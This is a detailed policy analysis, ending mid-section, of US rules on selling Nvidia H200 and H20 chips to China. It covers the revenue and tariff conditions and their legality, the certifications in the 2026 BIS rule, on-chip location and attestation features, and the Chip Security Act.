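Senators discussing permitted sales argued about the age of the chips. Huang wanted American companies to get each new generation first and Nvidia to be free to sell older ones worldwide. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked whether the Pentagon should decide when a chip was old enough to export, according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026). Huang replied that he would comply with any government policy. An age test, like a performance limit, requires no monitoring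 after the sale. It follows the same reasoning as the H200 approval, which allowed sales of a 2024 chip but not of Blackwell.

On-chip verification came up at the hearing as a way to catch smugglers. Huang wrote in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. On November 30 the company had said it would use the system with "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. EconoTimes reports that the programme would cover more than 100,000 chips already in use. Nvidia has not connected Fleet Intelligence to the H200 licences.

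Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept the technology (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He is well placed to know what his customers will tolerate, but he also has a reason to stress their reluctance, since an industry group that includes Nvidia has lobbied Congress against mandatory location tracking. Still, if a customer in Southeast Asia might refuse such a check, a state-supervised company in China seems even more likely to, unless the chips on offer are very good.

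Senators can next question Lutnick, whose department issued the H200 licences, on December 17. He has said publicly that he will appear, and the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

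## Payment as a condition and verification as a condition

Washington made payment a condition of approving both the H20 and the H200, but it required written promises only for the H200. Neither condition can replace on-chip verification, though BIS can check some of the promises much more easily than others.

### The 15 percent share of H20 sales

President Trump said of the August 2025 deal that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Jensen Huang "to pay us as a country something". In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), the lawyer Vivian Dong treats the remark as proof that the payment had nothing to do with security.

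The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) estimated that the 15 percent share would have been worth $1.1 billion on the $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia had expected to sell in the quarter to late April 2025. But in the quarter of the deal, Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s, 15 percent of which is $7.5 million.

The White House announced the share before anyone had settled how to collect it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details in mid-August. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. If so, a company that stopped paying might not have broken the terms of its licence.

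Lawyers doubted that the government could legally charge the money. The Export Control Reform Act bars any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The Export Clause objection is weaker for the H20, because Nvidia can ship the chip to China straight from Taiwan. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* makes this point, and Dong accepts that some court decisions support it. Dong argues more broadly that only Congress can raise taxes. Agencies may charge for the cost of a service, but 15 percent of a company's sales bears no relation to the cost of reviewing its application.

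### The 25 percent tariff on the H200

The H200 tariff depends on two documents from January 2026. The BIS rule offers case-by-case review only for exports that leave from the United States, so the chips must enter the country first, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. President Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes the 25 percent duty when they enter.

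The proclamation covers two narrow ranges of chips, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The first range, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers AMD's MI325X. The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups or government use, so it falls almost entirely on chips that will soon be re-exported. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

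Huang testified under oath to House members on December 1, 2026 that Trump first demanded 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales. Huang proposed 15 percent, and Trump decided on 25, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. A 25 percent charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales that Nvidia reported for its autumn quarter would come to about $600 million, assuming that customs officers valued the chips at their sale price.

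Turning the payment into a tariff gives the government a better legal argument than it had for the 15 percent share. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court has accepted that this power includes duties. The proclamation rests on an official finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but the Congressional Research Service doubts that the tariff fits the statute, because it exempts most chips that Americans will use and many of the others enter the country only because the BIS rule sends them there. On that view, the government is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Defenders can reply that the duty might still reach some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents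 on such tariffs.

The ban on licence fees may still apply, since "in connection with" could cover a charge that the government collects under a different law. No court appears to have interpreted those words. The Export Clause is a bigger problem here than it was for the H20, because the H200s leave from American soil. Dong cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance for export voyages because the insurance was an integral part of exporting. The clause can permit a charge that pays for a government service, but the Congressional Research Service thinks a percentage of the chips' value is unlikely to qualify.

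A court may never settle these questions. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse their licences if it lost the money. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to request company records. Dong argues that many others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers to the newly available chips, American buyers who face delays, and states that collect less tax on Nvidia's income.

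### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

An exporter seeking case-by-case review must certify several things about the chips and the buyer. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to confirm these certifications routinely "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it names no method and does not require buyers to admit inspectors. The table sorts the conditions by how BIS could check them.

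| Condition | Checked before shipment | Rests on the buyer's word | Could be checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Yes, by laboratory test of a sample | No | Little need |
| Cap of 50 percent of US sales | Yes, from the exporter's sales figures | No | Yes, from the same figures |
| No harm to US supply | Partly, from order and production data | No | Yes, if American customers report delays |
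| No military or weapons use | Only against lists of barred parties | Largely | Rarely, inside China |
| Customer screening | Only the buyer's description of it | Yes | Only from the buyer's records |
| List of remote users | Only against lists of barred parties | Yes | Only from the buyer's records |
| Limits on sharing trained models | No | Yes | Almost never |
| Physical security | Only the buyer's description of it | Yes | By a visit, if China allowed one |

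The exporter must show that the chip is under the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It must also report the chip's link speed, on-package memory and peak power use, and explain any change since the model's launch. This guards against a supplier quietly improving a chip that BIS has already assessed.

The third-party laboratory that tests each batch chooses its own sample and must have no financial stake in the sale. BIS told the public in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the tests verify "performance and security," but the rule's qualifications for laboratories mention only performance figures. A laboratory could therefore certify a batch without considering whether the chips can be tracked or tampered with.

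The rule's introduction caps the number of chips an exporter may ship to China at half the number it has shipped to American customers. The binding text applies the cap to total TPP instead. The two limits are equivalent for a single model, because every chip has the same score. The count runs from the model's launch to the date of the application, so the cap is cumulative, not annual. It also rules out any chip that Nvidia might design only for China, as it did the H20, because that chip would have no American sales.

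Estimates of the cap vary with estimates of past sales. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders assume that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, which would allow 850,000 for China. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire puts the limit at around one million and thinks the rule might allow another million of the older H100.

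The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This is hard to promise if taken literally, because the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. Egan and Sanders add that SK Hynix, the largest maker of the fast memory these chips need, had sold out through 2026. The condition protects only American customers, so an exporter could meet it while allied countries waited longer.

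The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no blacklisted party is involved. It also obtains a description of how the buyer screens its own customers (known as know-your-customer, or KYC) and passes it to BIS. The rule sets no minimum standard for the screening.

Many likely buyers are cloud companies that rent out computing power. They must name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The exporter must also verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the buyer will neither let barred parties use models trained on the chips nor pass a model's weights to anyone it has not disclosed. Weights are a file that a company can copy to another computer in minutes without changing anything about the chips.

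The exporter describes how the buyer physically secures the site. The rule does not specify guards, locks or inspections, and the description does not commit anyone to keeping the chips there.

BIS can check the conditions that concern the chips and the American market, but it relies on the buyer's word for those that concern what happens in China. On-chip verification could supply evidence about what happens there, most plausibly about whether the chips are still at the declared site. BIS's freedom to use "any methods" might let it ask for location reports without writing a new rule, though it has not tried.

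### Can BIS enforce the conditions?

Within days of the rule's publication, CNAS called its safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Egan and Sanders argued that once chips are inside China, a buyer can easily pass them to another company, and that shell companies make the true owner hard to identify. Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips. Egan and Sanders also think it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to screen out customers against the wishes of the Chinese Communist Party, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. Barred users may also be hard to recognise, since CSET found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

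McGuire agrees about the screening but concludes that the United States should deny China all AI chips. He argues that BIS has few means of proving that a certification is knowingly false. In his view, the supply condition and the buyers' military ties would block most or all sales if officials applied the rule faithfully, and a loose application would not address the dangers that led to the controls. Egan and Sanders also want strong controls, but they see location verification as a partial remedy because it could reveal chips moving to a military site. They accept that it would not stop a barred user from renting the chips remotely.

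Both critiques appeared before BIS had approved any sales under the rule. Better evidence came on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published confidential licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. This is slightly below the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, so the Hong Kong estimate is probably too high, unless BIS approved more after the period the records cover.

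The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Approving them did not necessarily break the rule, which bars military users as BIS defines them and does not mention the Pentagon's list. But it supports McGuire's prediction that officials would accept promises from companies whose government ties were publicly known. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

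The cap looks stronger. BIS licensed 580,000 H200s, about two-thirds of the limit Egan and Sanders estimated, although companies had requested far more than the cap would allow. BIS may have had other reasons for approving only a quarter of the chips requested, and some applications may still be pending, but the numbers are consistent with a cap that held. BIS can also check this condition from records in the United States. However, Egan and Sanders warn that the administration could approve exports above the cap whenever it chose.

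The administration's defence is strongest here. The rule's stated aims are to keep China's computing power from exceeding American "capabilities or supply capacity" and to keep sales from taking factory capacity from American customers. The thresholds, the cap and the supply condition all serve these aims, and none of them depends on a Chinese company telling the truth. Case-by-case review also lets officials refuse a particular buyer without banning sales to a whole country. Congress's 2026 spending package included at least $10 million for BIS to enforce its restrictions on who may use these chips and for what.

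This defends the rule as a way to keep an American lead, but the rule is also meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. Officials have answered that concern mainly by playing down the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the H20 and the MI308 raised no security concerns that called for export controls (Fortune, 2025). Lutnick dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). It is much harder to call the H200 weak, because it was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when Trump approved it.

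In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access that requires a licence for chips going to data centres abroad if they provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H200s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency presents this as a way to close a route through third countries. The January rule, by contrast, relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen their own customers for the H200s they hold in China.

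### Does a payment weaken the case for security conditions?

The differences between the three kinds of condition matter for this question.

| | Payment | Written conditions | On-chip verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals about use | Nothing | What the buyer chooses to declare | Where a chip is and, in some designs, what software it runs |
| What it deters | Sales with too little profit to cover the charge | Open sales to blacklisted parties | Moving chips undetected, if the feature resists tampering |
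| Who gains | The US Treasury | American chip customers, who keep priority in supply | The seller's government, and buyers who could not otherwise get the chips |
| Whether it can be withdrawn | The president can end the tariff at any time | BIS can revoke a licence, but the buyer keeps delivered chips | The owner can disconnect a chip; an operating licence would let the seller stop one |

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said the H20 deal signalled to China and American allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Chatham House made the argument more fully in *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), calling the choice "all-in or all-out". It argued that a 15 percent levy does not make a dangerous chip sale safer, and that the government has no reason to restrict a sale that is safe enough.

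But risk comes in degrees, and a government can reasonably allow a sale on conditions that reduce the danger. Chatham House's argument succeeds against requiring payment, which leaves the danger unchanged, but not against requiring verification, which would at least make some misuse easier to detect. The revenue, about $600 million in the best quarter so far, also could not plausibly compensate for a serious military risk.

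The Progressive Policy Institute warns that when the government earns money from a sale, officials have a reason to allow it even if it may do harm. The H200 tariff creates this incentive because it brings in more money with every chip that Nvidia ships, while the cap exists to limit that number. The charge also doesn't distinguish between chips. Huang told the House members that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25 percent on Blackwell. If Nvidia would pay on any chip, its willingness to pay doesn't show which chips are safe to sell.

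No published evidence shows that the administration relaxed a safeguard to raise revenue. The H20 deal included a payment and no published safeguards, but the H200 deal included a higher rate and the whole list of certifications, so payment and security conditions can coexist. However, the H200 is a far more powerful chip, and officials might have imposed stricter terms on its sale if there had been no payment.

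The payment condition most clearly undermines the testing requirement. Egan and Sanders observe that testing confirms what the chips can do and also gives the government a way to collect its money, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that collection is widely thought to be the real purpose. A sceptical buyer, ally or judge can therefore see a security measure as a way to raise money. Chatham House expects a similar loss of trust among allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which gave up sales because Washington told them China's access to advanced chips was a security threat. Any later request for on-chip verification would face the same suspicion, especially if officials installed the feature at the stop where they collect the tariff.

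A verification condition carries less legal risk than a payment condition. The Export Control Reform Act forbids licence fees and the Export Clause forbids export taxes, but neither forbids requiring a chip to report its location. If verification came in the same package as the tariff, a court ruling against the tariff could end verification too, because the administration might stop issuing the licences.

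## What on-chip features can prove about a chip sold to a rival

Once an H200 is in China, BIS knows little beyond what the buyer tells it about who uses the chip and what they run on it. Engineers have built or proposed four kinds of on-chip feature that could supply some evidence. They identify a chip (attestation), estimate its location, stop it from working without a current licence, or measure the calculations it performs.

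### Attestation

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip. The chip signs messages with the key, and anyone who has the matching public certificate can verify that the messages came from that chip.

Nvidia uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service it now presents as a defence against smuggling. A small program on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, and the chip signs them. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia server, which checks that they match the values Nvidia recorded when it built that firmware. The service repeats the check daily and whenever the customer asks.

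A pass shows that a genuine chip with unaltered firmware gave the answer, but not which building the chip is in, which company owns it or what it is calculating. To find out who should have the chip, an inspector must look it up in a sales register, which will be wrong if somebody resold the chip without reporting it.

The proof also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead, and their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Those tests don't show how well it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

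Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H200 but does not attest them. This may be a limit of the service rather than the chip, since researchers have demonstrated location checks that use attestation on the H100, another Hopper chip. The buyer has to install the service's software and let it contact Nvidia.

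### Location checks

The most developed way to locate a chip is to send it messages from "landmark" servers at known places and time its replies. The chip would sign each reply to show which chip sent it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is unsuitable because satellite signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and a smuggler can fake them.

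Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a chip replies to a server within 5 ms, the signal has travelled at most about 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Each extra millisecond of delay adds about 100 km to the chip's maximum distance.

Suppose a licence requires a chip to stay in Malaysia, and a landmark server is in Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so at a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, a chip there would need at least 2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 ms to reply. Ruling out the rest of China takes a reply in under about 20 ms, because the southern coast of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km away, should manage that easily.

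These figures assume the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector might use that speed, which would widen the 500 km circle to 750 km.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A chip in the next street could take 40 ms to answer over a bad connection, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far from the server. A quick reply does prove that it is near. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

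The checks would cost very little compared with Nvidia's licensed sales to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

A chip can reply only when someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network. The method is therefore of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and would have given no information about the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November 2026. An owner can also distort the timing by interfering with the network, and an adversary could take over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a particular place and putting many servers near the countries where smuggling is most likely, both of which would make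 cheating harder but not impossible.

### The limits of location checks inside China

Engineers designed location checks to show that a chip is not in China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method, uses Japan and China as its case study. But a chip that BIS licenses for a data centre in Shanghai is supposed to be in China.

A location check could still test whether the chip has stayed at the declared site, but its timing measurements are too coarse to reveal much. If the chip were in Shanghai, a server in Taipei, about 700 km away, could at best place it within a circle that also contains Hangzhou, Fuzhou and Xiamen. A server in Shanghai would do better, but the Chinese government could control its building and network. Even then, a timing error of half a millisecond adds 50 km of uncertainty, so the check could not distinguish a technology company from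 a military institute in the same city.

Location checks would be more useful for the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep outside mainland China. As with the chip in Malaysia, a quick reply to a server near the declared site would show that the buyer had kept the chips outside the mainland.

For a chip that BIS has licensed for China, it matters who holds the chip and what it computes. A location check that times the chip's replies can't establish either, because the chip replies just as quickly after its owner has rented it to a military contractor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same problem in third countries: a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The check at least rules out one kind of violation for a chip in Singapore,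 but it rules out very little for a chip in China.

### Operating licences

Of the four features, only an operating licence, the renewable key that CNAS describes, lets the seller stop a chip. The issuer signs a licence that names one chip and sets a limit on time or work. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it runs, and stops or slows sharply at the limit. Because the licence names one chip, a copy won't work on any other.

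A licence could limit how many operations a chip performs before the licence must be renewed. An H200 running at full speed performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 5.1 × 10²¹ in 30 days. A licence for that amount would last 30 days at full speed and 60 days at half speed. If the buyer passed the chip to a barred user the day after renewal, the new user would get up to a month of full-speed computing before the chip stopped. The issuer could cut that to a week by issuing smaller licences, but the buyer's data centre would then need the issuer's approval every week.

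Renewals are useful to the seller because the issuer can set conditions for them, such as a location reading or an inspection. A renewal by itself proves nothing about where the chip is or what it has done since the last one.

No major manufacturer is known to sell an AI accelerator that works this way for export control. The buyer could meet the technical requirements easily, because an employee could carry the licences in on a disk and the chips would not need an outside connection. Agreeing to the arrangement would be much harder politically, since it would let a foreign company or government idle the buyer's data centre. In 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling chips that already had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

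### Metering and classifying workloads

A metering feature would count a chip's activity, such as the operations it performs and the data it exchanges with other chips, and sign the totals. An inspector could add these up across a cluster. For example, 10,000 H200s running at half speed for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations. That is enough to train a large model, but an internet company could use as much in a month of answering users' questions.

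Classification is meant to distinguish training a model from running a finished one by the chips' pattern of activity. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle and exchange a lot of data after each step. Chips that run a finished model spend more time reading weights from memory. Software could often guess well from these signs, but a buyer who knew which signs it used would have a reason to disguise the work.

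Even a correct guess about the workload would not reveal its purpose, since training a model for online shoppers takes much the same calculations as training one for military analysts. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power, in which case a meter set to catch large jobs would miss them.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects figures on how busy each chip is, how much power it draws and how well its links are working, but Nvidia built it to help operators find faults and idle capacity. The collection program runs on the customer's own server, and Nvidia describes signatures for the firmware check but doesn't mention any for the activity figures. A seller relying on those figures would therefore have to trust the buyer's machines. A usage meter for chips sold to a rival state would have to sign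 its own totals and withstand tampering. The flexHEG that Aarne and Petrie describe could in principle do this, but it is still a design.

Metering and classification would also reveal more about the buyer than a location check would. The totals would show how much computing a company devotes to its next model, and when. A design could keep the details on the chip and report only whether the work stayed within an agreed limit, but the buyer would then have to trust whoever wrote the program that makes that judgment.

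### How two 2026 studies rate the methods

Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways to check chip exports that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could implement within about a year. They rated on-chip location checks as well as inspections and records.

| Method | Question | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Where is it? | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
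| On-site inspections | Where is it? | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Where is it? | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Where is it? | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Where is it? | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Where is it? | Novel | High | Not invasive |
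| Enhanced customer checks | Who has it? | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of exporters' customer checks | Who has it? | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | What is it for? | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | What is it for? | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

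Delay-based location verification is the only method in the table that uses an on-chip feature, and the only one that Avellar and Grunewald rate as both highly effective and not invasive. The methods that address who has a chip or what it is for all depend on records, and none rates above medium. A seller to China would therefore have to rely on these weaker methods.

Customer checks look for hidden owners before the sale but cannot monitor the buyer afterwards. To audit a cloud company, an inspector would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, how long they ran and how busy they were, then compare the result with the company's bills. Alibaba would keep the usage logs and bills itself.

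The "high" rating for location checks deserves some caution. Avellar and Grunewald give it to methods that three types of adversary, including well-resourced organisations with state links, would find hard to evade. But they say the ratings reflect their judgement rather than tests, and they describe ways to defeat the timing. They plan for places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, so the rating may not carry over to China.

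Inspections are also rated "high", although a determined owner can deceive inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors while conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining continuous location checks with inspections to follow up on anything odd. Inspecting chips in China would require the Chinese government's consent.

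The random return request comes closest to testing who controls a chip. BIS would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. Inside China, an on-time return would show that the buyer could still retrieve the chip, but not who had been using it.

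The same month, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET reached a more guarded conclusion. They judged the methods on whether they could be verified, how accurate and secure they were, and how easily inspectors could repeat them. They preferred timed replies to every other remote method, including video and mail-in inspections, and would use physical inspections to follow up leads. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, ranked return requests level with timed replies.

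CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks the debate has neglected. To avoid conflicts of interest, it would have a third party certified by BIS run the verification servers instead of the chipmakers. That would matter even more in a chips-for-verification trade, because Nvidia would otherwise be checking customers whose orders depended on the result.

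### What Nvidia offers and what it has said privately

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. TechInformed relayed a Reuters report that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The service is free, and customers install the program themselves. Nvidia has published the source code so they can see what it collects, and says the program only reads data and cannot change the server's settings.

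In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was extending the service to foreign neoclouds and making it compulsory for them, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must similarly join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

The new rule is the first test of how customers respond when a chipmaker, in this case Nvidia, requires location checks. It does not test how well the checks work against a hostile owner, because neoclouds want to keep buying Nvidia's chips and mostly operate in countries that cooperate with Washington. Nvidia has also not announced a plan to attest Hopper chips, such as the H200, through the service. Without a signature, the server could time a reply but could not be sure which chip had sent it.

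Nvidia seems to have been more confident about chip tracking in private than its industry has been in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

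Foster has a stake in the answer, nobody put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Still, his account fits Nvidia's later decision to require neoclouds to verify their chips' locations, which it probably would not have made if it thought the task infeasible.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act has become less prescriptive since its introduction. The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version offered as an addition to the annual defence bill, allows a year and a wider choice of methods.

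Under the June text, the Commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips going to or moving within any foreign country. The mechanism could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements, from an American-based company or another body the secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
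- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives the secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

An American company could give the second kind of assurance only if it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud provider could do that at a data centre in Malaysia, but not for an H200 that ByteDance owned and ran.

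The department could vary the method by region and by company. It could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require sellers and others in the supply chain to supply the information. The register would record who holds a chip based on these reports, not on evidence from the chip itself. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the secretary could waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage to foreign competitors and export-control powers had not solved the problem.

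The bill also limits what the secretary must do. It cannot "be construed to direct" him to require anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Nor does it direct him to apply the rules to chips in the United States. An operating licence would almost certainly count as hindering a chip's function. The bill would therefore help to spread location checks but leave out the only feature that could stop a chip in China.

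CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, goes too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause on kill switches means only that the bill itself does not require them. It does not bar the secretary from requiring them under other powers, and another clause preserves his existing enforcement authority.

The bill is an awkward fit for sales to China. It covers them because China is a foreign country, but the mechanism has to show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", meaning countries under an American arms embargo and any others the secretary names. China is under such an embargo, so an H200 licensed for Shanghai is already legally in a destination of concern. The bill doesn't make clear what the mechanism would have to detect if the buyer then gave the chip to a military laboratory in the same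 city.

One provision points toward a chips-for-verification trade. It would require the secretary to send Congress any recommendations for "more flexibility" over which countries could receive chips containing the mechanisms, and it does not exclude China. But the provision covers only recommendations, and Washington would learn little from these mechanisms about a chip that was meant to be in China.

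### Objections to the mechanisms

Laiba Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill makes inspections optional and only "periodic". Rehman thinks inspections need to be random or at very short notice to be worth much, and that the bill's deadlines are too long for the pace of AI. Avellar and Grunewald would allow unannounced inspections, and the June text doesn't stop the Commerce Department from choosing them.

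The industry's claim that the technology is infeasible has weakened. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that advanced chips already have the necessary attestation features and that developers have demonstrated timed checks on H100s. It adds that companies could choose another method if this one did not suit them, which answers the complaint about burden. Critics can still fairly call the technology untested, since no one has published a trial at scale against owners who were trying to cheat.

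The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned of security risks in an earlier version of the bill, which would also have required officials to assess mechanisms to verify a chip's workload, slow it down or shut it off. Code that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect every customer with the same chip.

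Supporters reply that a timed check needs very little from the chip. It does not give an exact location or expose the data the chip is processing, according to Transformer, and sites without an outside connection could use audits instead. The June text also directs officials to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when they consider stronger mechanisms. These are good answers for a feature that only identifies a chip and times its reply, but much weaker ones for features that read a workload or switch a chip off, which a seller to China would need most.

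## Whether verification makes the sale safe for the seller

A seller who accepts all the limits of on-chip features might still think that a sale with them is safe enough. That conclusion rests on five claims:

- The danger comes from particular uses of the chips, such as designing weapons.
- The features reveal those uses.
- They reveal them early enough to prevent harm.
- The seller can then act on what it learns.
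- The extra computing power is not dangerous in itself.

Verification makes the sale safe only if all of these are true, but it can still reduce the risk if some are false.

### Dangerous uses and ordinary ones

A general-purpose model can be put to new uses after its developer has finished it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. DeepSeek trains its models as general products, so an inspector watching the training chips would have seen an ordinary AI company at work. By contrast, an H200 that answers shoppers' questions for Alibaba does no harm if the only dangers are the weapons and surveillance uses that BIS cited for the 2022 controls.

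Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than build artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). If he is right, most of the chips would probably go into ordinary products, and the seller would only need to find the exceptions. On-chip features are poorly suited to this, because a location check cannot identify a chip's user and a meter cannot identify the purpose of a calculation. Customer records would help more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without them the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power. But the buyer keeps the records for chips inside China.

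### Acting in time

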